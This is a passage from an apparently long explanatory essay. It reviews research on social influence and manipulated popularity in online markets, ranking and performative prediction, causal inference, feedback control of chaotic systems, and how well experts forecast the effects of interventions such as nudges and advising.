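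Martin and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to chance, because adding more information had stopped improving their predictions. This argument is weaker than the evidence from parallel worlds, because their models sorted posts into 100 broad topics and could not distinguish a good joke from a bad one. The researchers accept that better measures might be found. They also simulated posts spreading through an artificial network. With perfect knowledge of a fairly uniform set of posts, predictions could be far more accurate than on Twitter. But small errors in estimating how contagious each post was, or slightly more variation between posts, considerably reduced the accuracy that was possible.

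They also ruled out "peeking", which means using a post's performance in its first hours to predict how it will do later. The two-song example shows why peeking works much better. A film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total takings. A distributor can use it to decide where to spend the remaining advertising budget, but it comes too late to help anyone decide which film to make.

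## Can someone decide which option becomes popular?

A record company that can't predict which of its songs will be a hit may still be able to make one a hit. It could buy the song some early downloads, or persuade a website to put it at the top of the list. Early pushes help on average, but their effects are usually small and often fade. Whoever decides what visitors see, and in what order, can change far more of their choices, though people who try a bad song still tend not to download it.

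### Turning the chart upside down

In *Leading the Herd astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts tested what happens when the owner of a market lies about what is popular. They opened another market of 48 songs, sorted by downloads like the ranked version of MusicLab, and 12,207 people took part. In two worlds, they let real download counts build up and then reversed them. The most popular song received the count of the least popular one and dropped to the bottom of the list, the second most popular swapped with the 47th, and so on. The site then added real downloads to the false counts, so later visitors could gradually undo the reversal.

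For most songs, the false popularity became at least partly real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. The false chart also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and reduced total downloads.

Van de Rijt reanalysed the 24 pairs of songs that had swapped places. In 20 of them, the swap had put the worse song ahead. In all 20, the better song then received a larger share of new downloads than its share of the false counts, and in most it received more new downloads than the other song. The song that had been most popular was at the greatest disadvantage, because visitors now had to scroll to the end of the list to find it. Among the second half of the visitors after the swap, it still received more downloads than the song that had taken its place, by 75 to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

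These results are compatible with Salganik and Watts's finding that most songs fulfilled the false prophecy. Suppose a weak song would have had 20 downloads with an honest chart and gets 50 with a false one, while its better rival gets 60. The false chart has more than doubled the weak song's downloads without making it the more popular of the two. If the band earns money from each download, it has earned more because of the false chart, even if the song's advantage later disappears.

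*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) helps to explain both the recovery and the loss of downloads. It uses the original MusicLab data to model each choice as two steps, trying a song and then deciding whether to download it, and finds that popularity affected only the first. Suppose 60% of the people who try a good song download it, compared with 20% for a bad one. A false chart that sends 100 listeners to the bad song instead of the good one then reduces total downloads by 40. But most of the few people who still try the good song download it, so its count climbs again.

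### One vote or one donation

Hardly anyone can falsify a whole chart, but a single early vote, which anyone can cast, can also affect popularity. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly gave comments on a news site an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. According to MIT News, the site resembles Reddit and the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. An early up-vote increased the likelihood of positive ratings by 32% and raised the final score by 25% on average.

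Down-votes made little difference to the average final score because some readers followed the negative vote while others corrected it, and the two reactions cancelled out (Taylor 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*). The study also found little sign that up-votes merely attracted more generous voters, so at least part of the effect of up-votes must come from people changing their opinions.

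In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a similar test on Reddit. The site ranks posts by score, so an early up-vote can also improve a post's position. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post and gave it an up-vote, a down-vote or nothing, after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later, it recorded the post's score. Across 93,019 posts, an up-vote raised the average final score by 11% and a down-vote lowered it by 5%.

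The results for comments are less reliable. A down-vote appeared to cut the average score by 37%, while an up-vote had no clear effect on the average. The program was supposed to give each treatment to a third of the comments, but the data contain 35,704 up-voted comments and only 28,952 without an added vote. Random assignment would almost never produce such a large gap, so something else must have affected which comments were in each group.

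Up-voters and down-voters want opposite outcomes, so comparing their results shows whether a vote can steer a post. On Reddit, the gap between the average final scores of up-voted and down-voted posts was 16% of the average score of posts without an added vote. An added vote therefore does steer a post on average, but it doesn't let anyone decide that a particular post will succeed. An up-vote made a score of 2,000 or more about 25% more likely. If one post in 200 normally reaches that score, one in 160 would with the extra vote.

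Other websites respond in much the same way. Healy (2014), in *Success Breeds Success up to a Point*, describes experiments in which van de Rijt and three co-authors gave early support at random on four sites. They donated to new projects on Kickstarter, rated reviews on Epinions as "very helpful", gave awards to productive Wikipedia editors and added 12 signatures to petitions on Change.org. The Wikipedia editors went on to receive noticeably more awards from other people. The averages for the other sites, without the researchers' own contributions, were as follows:

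| Site | Later support without a push | Later support with a push |
|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | 1.11 donations | 2.49 donations |
| Epinions | 11.4 positive ratings | 14.9 positive ratings |
| Change.org | 1.74 signatures | 2.32 signatures |

The difference for petitions could easily be due to chance. The effect on Kickstarter was much clearer, since 70% of the projects with an early donation attracted at least one other donor, compared with 39% of those without one.

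### Does a bigger push buy more?

The same team also arranged for some Kickstarter projects to have one early donor, others four and others none. Each donor gave 1% of the funding goal. Of the projects with no early donor, 32% went on to attract further support, compared with 74% of those with one and 87% of those with four. The difference between one donor and four was too small to rule out chance.

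Later donations follow a similar pattern. Van de Rijt reports that projects with four early donors received 8.2 times as many later donations as projects with none, but only 1.9 times as many as projects with one. The first donor therefore multiplied later donations by about 4.3. If a project would have received one later donation without help, the first early donor added about 3.3 and the next three added about 1.3 each on average. On Epinions, reviews with four early ratings did no better than those with one. Early donations also made no difference to how many projects reached their funding goal, which is presumably what their creators cared about most.

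Giving petitions many early signatures attracted very few additional ones. *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with 400 petitions about economic inequality on Change.org, each given 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from real supporters. Most later signatures came from people who signed many of the petitions, including one person who signed 321. Among people who signed only one, the average rose from 0.47 signatures per petition for those given 5 early signatures to 0.81 for those given 59. At that rate, it takes about 150 early signatures to gain one more from this group.

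The petitions were unpopular to begin with, and the effect might be larger for more appealing ones. But in a laboratory study by Margetts and colleagues, which van de Rijt also reanalysed, the share of people willing to sign a petition rose only from 62% to 67% when it appeared to have over a million signatures instead of fewer than 100.

In the Change.org experiment, none of the pushes was large enough to get a petition onto the site's home page or its list of popular petitions. The site sets the threshold for appearing there, and a push that crossed it would have brought the petition many more readers as well as a larger number beside its title.

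### When a head start lasts

A head start can last if people respond strongly enough to the mere fact that an option is ahead, and *The marginal majority effect* gives a minimum for how often this happens. Let M be the jump in the probability of choosing an option when it moves from slightly behind to slightly ahead. Let d be the difference in appeal, meaning the gap between the shares who would choose each option if both were equally popular. If M is larger than d, the probability that the less appealing option stays ahead for good, with no outside help, is at least

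2(M − d)(1 − d) / [(1 − d)(1 − d + M) + 2M]

In the earlier example, 45% of people would choose A and 55% would choose B, so d is 0.1. If the leader gains 10 percentage points and the other option loses 10, M is 0.2, and A ends up ahead at least 13% of the time. A seller can make A far more likely to end up ahead by buying it a large early lead.

If the gain and the loss are only 3 points, M is 0.06 and the lead fades. Suppose the seller fakes 110 choices for A when B has only 10. If 48% of newcomers then choose A and 52% choose B, A's lead of 100 shrinks by 4 for every 100 newcomers and is gone after about 2,500. Until then, A attracts 48% of newcomers instead of the 42% it would attract while trailing, a gain of about 150 customers. That could be worthwhile if a fake choice costs less than a real sale earns.

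In van de Rijt's experiment, the better option recovered from roughly this head start on all seven questions, each with 3,500 later participants. Across all the questions from three experiments in the 2026 analysis, the less appealing option finished ahead in at least one trial in 28 of the 29 cases where M was larger than d, but in only 5 of the other 26.

A site's designers can influence M, for example by displaying ranks prominently. In the experiment on political opinions, where participants saw only which party was more favourable, M ranged from about 0.07 to 0.35. In van de Rijt's experiment, where participants saw exact counts, the jump was between about 0.06 and 0.17 for four of the questions and less noticeable for the others. The two experiments also asked different questions, so the display may not explain the whole difference.

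### Choosing the order of the list

Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2015), in *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets*, asked whether a site could use its control over the list to make success more predictable. They simulated a market with the two-step model of Krumme and colleagues. The probability that the next visitor tries song i is

P(i) = vᵢ(αAᵢ + Dᵢ) / Σⱼ vⱼ(αAⱼ + Dⱼ)

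vᵢ is the visibility of the song's current position, Aᵢ is how attractive its name and band are, Dᵢ is its downloads so far, and α is the weight given to Aᵢ relative to Dᵢ. Someone who tries the song downloads it with probability qᵢ, its quality. The original MusicLab list sorted songs by downloads. Abeliuk and colleagues instead choose the order that maximises expected downloads from the next visitor, which is the sum of P(i) × qᵢ over all songs.

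For example, suppose two songs, X and Y, have equally attractive names, so αA is 10 for both. X has a quality of 0.6 and Y has a quality of 0.3, but by luck Y has 30 downloads and X has 10. The top position is three times as visible as the second.

- **Sorted by downloads:** Y is on top, with a weight of 3 × 40 = 120 against 20 for X, so 86% of visitors try Y. It gets 75% of new downloads, the same as its share so far. As the counts grow and the names matter less, its share rises further.
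- **Sorted by expected downloads:** X is on top, with a weight of 3 × 20 = 60 against 40 for Y, so 60% of visitors try X. It now gets 75% of new downloads and should overtake Y within about 80 visitors.

The second order also produces about 48 downloads per 100 visitors, compared with 34 for the first.

The operator doesn't need to know in advance how good the songs are. In the simulation, ten trial listeners provide a first estimate for each song, and the operator updates it with every later visitor. If 3 of the ten download a song, and then 120 of the next 190 people who try it do too, the estimate rises from 0.30 to 123/200, or about 0.62. The operator records how many people tried the song as well as how many downloaded it, because with downloads alone the operator couldn't tell a good song from one that many people happened to try.

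Abeliuk and colleagues ran 400 simulations with 50 songs and 20,000 listens each. When a song's name gave no clue to its quality, their ranking produced almost the same results in every run, and the best song had about ten times as many downloads as the others. When the songs were sorted by downloads instead, the best one sometimes ended up with very few. But their ranking also made the market more unequal.

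A good song with an unattractive name is harder to make popular. *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2018) gives a condition under which the better of two songs loses even from the top position. Suppose X is the better song, but Y's name is nine times as attractive. The top position triples X's chances and its quality doubles them, which together make only a sixfold advantage, so Y gains downloads faster at first. Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that Y will dominate. Their formula seems to imply that X would eventually catch up, because each download of X attracts six times as many new ones as a download of Y, but that could take longer than the market lasts. When they simulated a market where the best songs had the least attractive names, the ranking didn't single out the best song, though it still favoured good ones.

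This evidence comes from simulated listeners, whose quality ratings are fixed and who all have the same tastes. If seeing a high count also makes people enjoy a song more, the operator's estimate of quality will partly reflect the earlier ranking. Abeliuk and colleagues argue that their ranking would still increase downloads in that case, but some of the winner's apparent quality would then come from the site. Some evidence from real people suggests that order matters. Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment by Lerman and Hogg in which people read and rated posts in various orders. Sorting by popularity gave very inconsistent results. A random order gave the least biased ratings but showed people a lot of dull posts.

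The ranking makes the market predictable by helping the song that people already like most, so this predictability doesn't mean that an operator can make any song win. By the same formula, an operator who always puts Y on top in the two-song example will make it win, because Y is then three times as visible as X and half as good. The operator would give up more than a quarter of the downloads at the start, and more later. If X's quality were more than three times Y's, X would eventually win even from second place. Salganik and Watts put the best songs in an even worse position, but they falsified the chart only once and then let real downloads correct it.

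### Forecasts that change the outcome

A site can also influence its visitors by publishing a forecast. In ordinary machine learning, a model's expected error is an average over data that would be the same whatever the model predicted. In performative prediction, as Perdomo and colleagues define it, the data depend on the model:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ is the published model, D(θ) is the distribution of outcomes after people react to the model, and ℓ is the error on a single case. A model is stable if it is the best model for the data that result from publishing it.

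Suppose a site forecasts what percentage of visitors will download a song, and the true percentage is always 10 plus half the forecast. A forecast of 10% leads to 15%. If the site then forecasts 15%, the result is 17.5%, and each further correction halves the error. The stable forecast is 20%, because 10 plus half of 20 is 20. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model in this way if people's reactions are weak enough and the error function is well behaved.

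In this example, a site that wants more downloads has to give up accuracy. It could forecast 40%, and 30% of visitors would download the song, but anyone could see that the forecast had been wrong. A forecaster doesn't face this tradeoff if people respond mainly to who is ahead. In the choice where 45% would pick A on their own and the leader gains 10 points, a trusted forecaster could announce either that A will win with 55% or that B will win with 65%, and either forecast would come true. The forecaster can choose the winner and still have a perfect record, so checking past forecasts against results would not reveal the influence.

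The formula for performative power, Hardt and colleagues' measure of a platform's influence, is

P = max over f of (1/n) Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

For each of n users u, z(u) is what the user does now and z_f(u) is what the same user would do if the platform took action f. Suppose 1,000 visitors to a music site each pick one song, and the distance between z(u) and z_f(u) is 1 if a visitor's pick changes and 0 if it doesn't. Reversing the list of songs would change 400 picks, and a new colour scheme would change 20. If no action available to the site would change more than 400 picks, its performative power is 400/1,000, or 0.4.

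The experiments allow some rough comparisons on this scale. In MusicLab, sorting the songs by downloads raised the share of visitors who listened to the most popular one from about 20% to almost 50%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the order changed the choices of at least 30% of visitors, so the site's power over what people listened to was at least about 0.3. Showing an option as slightly ahead instead of slightly behind changed at least 6% to 17% of choices on the four questions where this had the most effect in van de Rijt's experiment. Showing a million signatures instead of fewer than 100 changed at least 5% of choices. On Change.org, one early signature led to only about 0.006 more signatures in total from the people who saw the petition.

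A site's operator can also apply its choice to every visitor, and it can test two rankings on different visitors and keep the one that works better. Someone who buys votes has to compete with rivals who can buy them too, and the votes influence other people only if the site displays them. The operator can hide the counts, as MusicLab did with downloads for a fifth of its visitors.

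## If an outcome cannot be predicted, can it still be steered?

The operator of a music site can test two rankings on different visitors and keep the better one without forecasting how any song will do. This seems to conflict with the common-sense idea that nobody can aim at what they can't foresee. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. To steer an outcome, an adviser has to choose the action that brings it closest to the goal.
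2. To choose that action, the adviser has to know what outcome each action would lead to.
3. Nobody can predict individual lives or hit songs with much accuracy.
4. So the adviser doesn't know what outcome each action would lead to.
5. So the adviser can't steer.

Step 3 is true of most outcomes researchers have studied, but step 2 is mistaken. To choose between two actions, an adviser only needs to know how their results would differ, and can know this fairly well while knowing little about either result. An adviser who will see the client again can also leave some choices until later. Each reply applies only under certain conditions, and the argument still holds where neither does.

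### The difference an action makes

The standard definition of what an action changes comes from the statistician Donald Rubin. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, explains it with two potential outcomes for each person u. Yₜ(u) is what would happen with the treatment, and Y꜀(u) is what would happen without it. The treatment effect on that person is the difference:

Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u)

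If a student would have a grade average of 2.4 with a tutor and 2.1 without one, the tutor's effect is 0.3. The effect is also 0.3 for a student who would average 3.6 with a tutor and 3.3 without one. Family, health and luck may explain why the second student does better, but they raise both of that student's possible averages by the same amount, so they don't change the tutor's effect.

Nobody can observe both potential outcomes, because each student either has the tutor or doesn't. Holland calls this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". He gives the example of a pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course. We will never know how that pupil would have done on the old course. His contrasting example is a light switch, which we can test by flicking it on and off, because the room stays the same in the meantime and one flick doesn't alter the result of the next. Another solution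 is to compare two identical units. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, gives the example of identical twins, assuming that only the treatment could make them differ, but research on twins shows that this assumption is rarely safe.

The average effect is much easier to find, because it equals the difference between two averages:

E[Yₜ − Y꜀] = E[Yₜ] − E[Y꜀]

The two averages on the right can come from different people. If a coin toss decides who gets a tutor, the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, and the gap between their average grades estimates the average effect. With 800 people in each group, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would be four times the standard error of the estimate, however hard it was to predict any one person's result.

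An average effect can still mislead an adviser about one client. Holland warns that if effects vary a lot, the average may be irrelevant to a particular person, however carefully researchers estimate it. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that very different individual effects can produce the same average. Suppose advice raises the share of people who find a job from 50% to 55%. It may have helped 5% of them and harmed nobody, or it may have helped 50% and kept another 45% from finding jobs they would otherwise have found. An experiment would give the same result in both cases, no matter how many people took part.

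Better predictions narrow this range. Suppose advisers can distinguish two equally large groups of clients, one with a 10% chance of finding a job without advice and the other with a 90% chance, and the advice raises both chances by five percentage points. In the first group, only 10% would have found a job without the advice, so it harmed at most 10%. In the second group, only 5% are without a job after the advice, so it harmed at most 5%. The maximum share harmed across both groups falls from 45% to 7.5%. An adviser who predicts poorly can therefore know that some advice works on average but be unable to rule out that it harms many clients.

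### One person and a million people

Suppose half of a population, chosen at random, receives an action worth 0.2 standard deviations. Its contribution to the variance is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.01

or about 1% of the total. A model that knew exactly who had received the action, and nothing else, would have an R² of 0.01 and reduce the typical error by half of one percent.

The action does slightly more for the person who receives it. If outcomes follow a bell curve, it raises that person's chance of being above the old median from 50% to about 58%. An adviser trying to get one particular client above that median will still fail 42% of the time. To be 95% sure of success, the adviser would need an action worth about 1.6 standard deviations, which is eight times as strong. The argument is therefore nearly right for one client and one ordinary piece of advice, because the adviser can only improve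 the client's odds.

With a million clients, the position is very different. Suppose advice raises each person's chance of some outcome from 50% to 55%, and their outcomes are independent. The expected total rises by 50,000. The standard deviation of the total due to chance is

√(1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 500

The shift is 100 times as large as the chance variation. Nobody can predict who the extra 50,000 people will be, but a ministry could count on getting very nearly that many. With only 100 people, the shift and the chance variation would both be 5 people.

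The ministry also has to be right about the five-point effect. If the true effect could be anywhere from 2 to 8 points, the total could rise by anywhere from 20,000 to 80,000, and adding more people would not reduce that uncertainty in percentage terms.

### When more people stop helping

The calculation for a million people also fails if they copy one another, as listeners do when they can see a chart. Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's outcomes, p the probability of the outcome, and n the number of people. The variance of the share who have the outcome is

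p(1 − p) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

With p at 0.5 and ρ at 0.05, the standard deviation of the share falls toward √(0.25 × 0.05), or about 11 percentage points, as n grows. It doesn't fall to zero because increasing n shrinks only the 1/n term and leaves ρ unchanged.

| Number of people | Standard deviation of the share, independent people | Standard deviation of the share, correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
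| 100 | 5 points | 12.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 11.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 11.2 points |

A correlation of 0.05 between two people is hard to notice. If one of them picks a certain song over its rival, the chance that the other does too is 52.5% instead of 50%. Yet if every pair in a group of a million people is correlated this way, the share who pick the song varies as much as it would among 20 people choosing independently. If the million people choose independently, raising everyone's chance of picking the song from 50% to 55% makes it nearly certain to win a majority. With a correlation of 0.05, the same change raises its chance of a majority only to about 67%. Outcomes can be correlated because people copy each other, or because something affects them all, such as a recession that changes everyone's job prospects.

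Copying also makes effects harder to measure. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) write in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that researchers usually assume treating one person doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. An advertisement for a song breaks this assumption if people who never saw it choose the song because others chose it. Researchers then have to compare whole groups, as in MusicLab's parallel worlds.

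Averaging over many separate crowds makes the overall outcome more predictable. If 1,000 towns don't influence one another and the share in each varies by 11 points, the average share varies by only about 0.35 points. The average effect of a campaign run separately in every town is therefore more predictable than a record's success on a single national chart.

### Accurate forecasts with little effect

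An adviser can also predict an outcome and still fail to change it. Schools in Wisconsin use a system that estimates how likely each pupil in grades 5 to 8 is to finish high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the system sorted pupils well. About 97% of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those it labelled high-risk.

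To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below the cutoffs, who were nearly identical apart from the label. A higher-risk label appeared to raise the chance of graduating on time by 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so it may have made no difference. If so, one possible reason is that schools learned who was at risk without getting enough guidance or money to help them. Perdomo and colleagues also argue that facts about schools and districts would have picked out an equally suitable group without individual forecasts, partly because just five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts.

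A forecast can direct help to the wrong people. Liu and colleagues distinguish between choosing people by how badly they would do without help, E[Y꜀ | X], and choosing them by how much help would change their outcomes, E[Yₜ − Y꜀ | X], where X is what is on record about them. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, tested both methods with data from an experiment at community colleges in New York. Half of 25,167 students received extra texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid applications. The reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%.

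The researchers then worked out what would have happened if the colleges had reminded only half of the students:

| Which half to remind | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Students least likely to apply without a reminder | less than a third |
| A random half | half |
| Students with the largest effects, estimated directly | about 68% |
| Students with the largest effects, estimated from their predicted chance of applying | about 75% |

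The students who seemed to need a reminder most were also the least likely to respond to one. Many had probably left college or had other reasons not to apply. The best method favoured students with a middling chance of applying, who were close enough to applying that a text message could change what they did. That method still used a forecast, but researchers needed an experiment to learn how to use it to choose students.

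Improving forecasts may also be a poor use of money. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares the benefits of better predictions and wider access to a programme. When a model explains about 20% of the variation, as most current systems do, wider access usually brings the larger gain.

### Correcting course

In all these examples, the adviser acts without seeing the result. A thermostat works without a weather forecast because it responds to the current temperature, and similar feedback can keep a household's savings near a target.

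Suppose the household's balance moves up or down by a random amount each month, with a standard deviation of 100 euros, and these changes accumulate. After three years, the typical distance from the target is √36 × 100, or 600 euros. Now suppose an adviser checks the balance every month and gets the household to make up half of any gap. The variance V of the gap then settles where

V = (½)² × V + 100²

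This gives a V of about 13,300 and a typical gap of 115 euros. The monthly changes are as random as before, but anyone who knows the adviser is at work can forecast the balance three years ahead to within about 115 euros. The outcome is predictable only because it is steered, so the argument has the order backwards in this case.

### Keeping a chaotic system in place

Feedback can work even in a system where tiny errors ruin any long forecast. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, demonstrated this on a computer with the Hénon map, a rule that turns one pair of numbers into the next:

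xₙ₊₁ = A − xₙ² + 0.3yₙ, and yₙ₊₁ = xₙ

When A is 1.4, x and y jump around without ever settling into a pattern. If both equalled a particular value, about 0.88, they would stay there forever. But this state is unstable, because a small gap from that value nearly doubles at every step. A gap of 0.001 becomes as large as the system's ordinary swings within about a dozen steps.

The controller can make small changes to A. The reasoning is easier to follow for a system with just one number. Let δ be its distance from the target state, and let λ be the factor by which that distance grows at each step. Changing the control by p moves the state at which the system would stay put by gp, so the next distance from the target is

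δ′ = gp + λ(δ − gp)

Setting δ′ to zero gives the right correction:

p = λδ / [(λ − 1)g]

If λ is 2 and g is 1, a distance of 0.01 requires a correction of 0.02. In practice, a small error always remains, so the controller measures again and makes another correction. In the Hénon map, the controller only has to cancel the part of the distance that grows, since the rest shrinks on its own.

The controller can work without the system's equations. It can record the system's behaviour for a while, find a state the system keeps nearly returning to, and estimate λ and g from the record. It then waits until the system comes close to that state before making corrections. Later in 1990, experimenters used the method to control a physical system and switch it between two patterns at will.

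The controller still has to predict one step ahead. If λ is 2, so errors double at each step, and each measurement is off by 0.0001, a correction at every step leaves an error of about 0.0002. If the controller can act only once every ten steps, the error grows to about 0.1. With feedback, a controller that can act often enough needs only short forecasts, which are easy to make even when a long one is impossible.

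Ott and colleagues point out that chaos can be an advantage. A small push barely changes a system with a stable rhythm, but in a chaotic system it can select any one of many patterns, provided the pattern already exists in the system. The smaller the permitted corrections, the longer it takes on average for the system to come close enough to the chosen pattern for control to begin. Random noise can also knock the system away from that pattern, and control can't resume until it returns.

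A chaotic system will eventually pass near the target again, but people's lives don't return to earlier states in this way. The experiment disproves the general claim that nobody can control what they can't predict, but it doesn't show that an adviser could do the same with a person or a market.

### What feedback needs

An adviser first needs recent information. Suppose the household has been 100 euros below its target for several months, with no further random changes. The adviser's figures are two months old, and each month the adviser has the household correct the whole gap they show. By the third month, the household is 200 euros above the target, and by the eighth it is 400 euros below. Smaller corrections would avoid these swings but take longer to work. For physical systems that change faster than a controller can respond, *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing,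 Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) calculates each correction one or more cycles in advance. This makes control possible again but requires a longer forecast.

The adviser also needs to see the client repeatedly. If the household in the first savings example had its balance checked only once a year, the typical gap would reach about 350 euros just before each visit, even if each visit closed it completely. But frequent checks are useless if the adviser has no effective way to respond. Wisconsin's schools received new risk scores every year, but a score alone could not keep a pupil in school.

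Finally, mistakes have to be reversible, as was the case with Charles's term of schoolwork in the basement. An adviser can treat a new study routine or a monthly budget as a trial. Having a child, selling a house or leaving school is much harder to undo, so feedback helps least with these decisions and foresight matters most.

Waiting for more information can be a mistake. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) models a planner who can spend a fixed budget immediately or over time. A planner who waits learns more about who needs help, but a pupil who is struggling in the autumn may have left school by the time the forecast is reliable.

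### One conversation or several years

An adviser who sees a client repeatedly can learn what works for that client, rather than relying on what works for people in general. Suppose someone's sleep varies from night to night with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, and giving up coffee would add 20 minutes. Alternating between coffee and no coffee, for 70 days of each, would measure the effect with a standard error of about 10 minutes, just enough to detect it. As with Holland's light switch, this works only if the person's sleep is otherwise stable and the effect of coffee wears off quickly. The method can't be used to compare two careers, because nobody can switch back and forth between them in this way.

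A large trial at 11 American public universities shows how hard it can be to put repeated advice into practice. Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment* reports on about 10,000 students who had low incomes or whose parents had not been to college. A randomly chosen half got their own adviser, who usually had no more than 150 students. The advisers helped with degree plans, received alerts when a student seemed to be in trouble, and contacted students to offer help. After six years, 70% of each group had graduated.

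Some universities never managed to offer every part of the programme. Ten of the 11 ended it after three years, and then the pandemic disrupted advising. Georgia State, the only one to continue for all six years, had a graduation rate seven percentage points higher among students with an adviser. This is weak evidence that feedback takes time to work. With about 480 students in each group, the gap is a little over two standard errors, and among 11 universities at least one gap that large would appear by chance about a fifth to a quarter of the time. Georgia State had also led the project and had already improved its own advising. At the University of California, Riverside, students with an adviser were five percentage points less likely to have graduated or still be enrolled.

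Another American programme, Bottom Line, had better results. According to NCAN, an association of organisations that help students get into college, an offer of Bottom Line's advising made students 7.6 percentage points more likely to earn a bachelor's degree within five years of leaving high school. Neither trial compared repeated advice with the same advice given once, so we can't tell how much the repetition contributed. If the offer kept nobody from graduating, that gain means only about one in 13 of the students who received it earned a degree in that time because of it.

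## How well can anyone foresee the effects of an intervention?

An adviser needs some idea of what each available action would change, but doesn't need a forecast of the client's life. Researchers can test for this knowledge by asking people to forecast an experiment's result before running it. Experts tend to overestimate the size of effects, and they struggle to pick the best of several good ideas. Pooled forecasts are much better than those of single experts, and language models can now forecast the average results of many experiments with some accuracy.

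### Fifty-four ways to get people to the gym

*Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman et al., 2021) describes an experiment with 61,293 members of an American fitness chain. Thirty scientists from 15 universities, working in small teams, designed 54 four-week digital programmes to encourage exercise. The researchers call this a megastudy, which *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines as a very large field experiment that tests many treatments at the same time, in one sample and on the same outcome. A programme therefore can't look good merely because its designers tried it on more motivated people.

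About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly gym visits, by between 9% and 27%. The best one gave people a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout. Only 8%, or about four, changed behaviour beyond the four weeks. Some of those four may be flukes, because one or two of the 54 would pass the usual statistical test by luck even if none had a lasting effect.

The researchers also asked more than 300 experts to predict which programmes would work best. The experts' predictions did not match the programmes that led to the most visits, according to *Physical activity*, a report in the local newspaper Ventura Breeze.

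This was a hard test. Specialists had designed all the programmes, so the obviously bad ideas were already gone. Even if all 54 had been equally effective, chance alone would have put the winner more than two standard errors above the average, and no expert could have named it in advance. For the same reason, the winner's 27% is probably an overestimate. The experts couldn't rank a set of plausible ideas, which advisers often have to do, but they might still have been able to tell a plausible idea from a useless one.

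The most effective interventions in later megastudies have had little in common. One megastudy tested 22 text messages about flu vaccination on 689,693 customers of Walmart pharmacies. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* reports that it worked best to tell people a flu shot was "waiting" for them and to remind them more than once. Another tested 25 short online treatments for political hostility on 32,059 Americans. *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* reports that the most successful ones drew attention to what likeable people with different politics have in common.

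The intervention that works best in one setting may not work best in another. In *Megastudy scepticism*, Collins points out that the people in the gym study belonged to one chain, had signed up for a programme to build better exercise habits, and were rewarded with Amazon points. Collins doubts that we learn more from one megastudy than from an equivalent set of experiments in different settings. An employer who wants staff to cycle to work would still have to run a new trial.

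### One expert or many

The gym forecasts are a single case, but DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast for each project was a good guide to which projects would have larger effects. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people. Expertise in the particular field didn't help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

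*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists' predictions were never better than simple rules of thumb and often worse, because the scientists' predictions were noisy and too optimistic.

Averaging removes the noise but not the optimism. Suppose forecasters overestimate an effect by 0.05 standard deviations on average, and their individual forecasts vary around that with a standard deviation of 0.20. One forecaster's typical error is

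√(0.05² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.21

Averaging 50 independent forecasts shrinks the second term to 0.20²/50 and reduces the typical error to about 0.06. Nearly all of the remaining error is shared optimism. Scaling the forecasts down could reduce that too, if people are optimistic to a similar degree each time, but a client who consults one expert gets neither the averaging nor the scaling.

### Nudges in journals and in government

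Experts may expect too much of interventions because the studies they read report larger effects than interventions usually have. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a reworded letter. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared nudges in academic journals with 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, which included every trial run by two of the largest government "nudge units" in the United States. Nudges raised the share of people who did what was encouraged by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journals and 1.4 points in the nudge units. An agency relying on the journals would expect one extra response for every 11 or 12 people it contacted, but would need to contact about 71.

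Selective publication, made worse by small samples, accounts for about 70% of the gap. Suppose a nudge truly adds 2 points and is tested in many trials, each with a standard error of 4 points. If journals publish only significant increases, an estimate has to be at least 7.8 points to be published. Only about 7% of the trials would reach that threshold, and their average estimate would be 9.6 points, nearly five times the true effect. In larger trials with a standard error of 0.5 points, almost every result would be published, and the published average would be close to 2. Most of the remaining gap arises because the nudge units tested different kinds of nudge.

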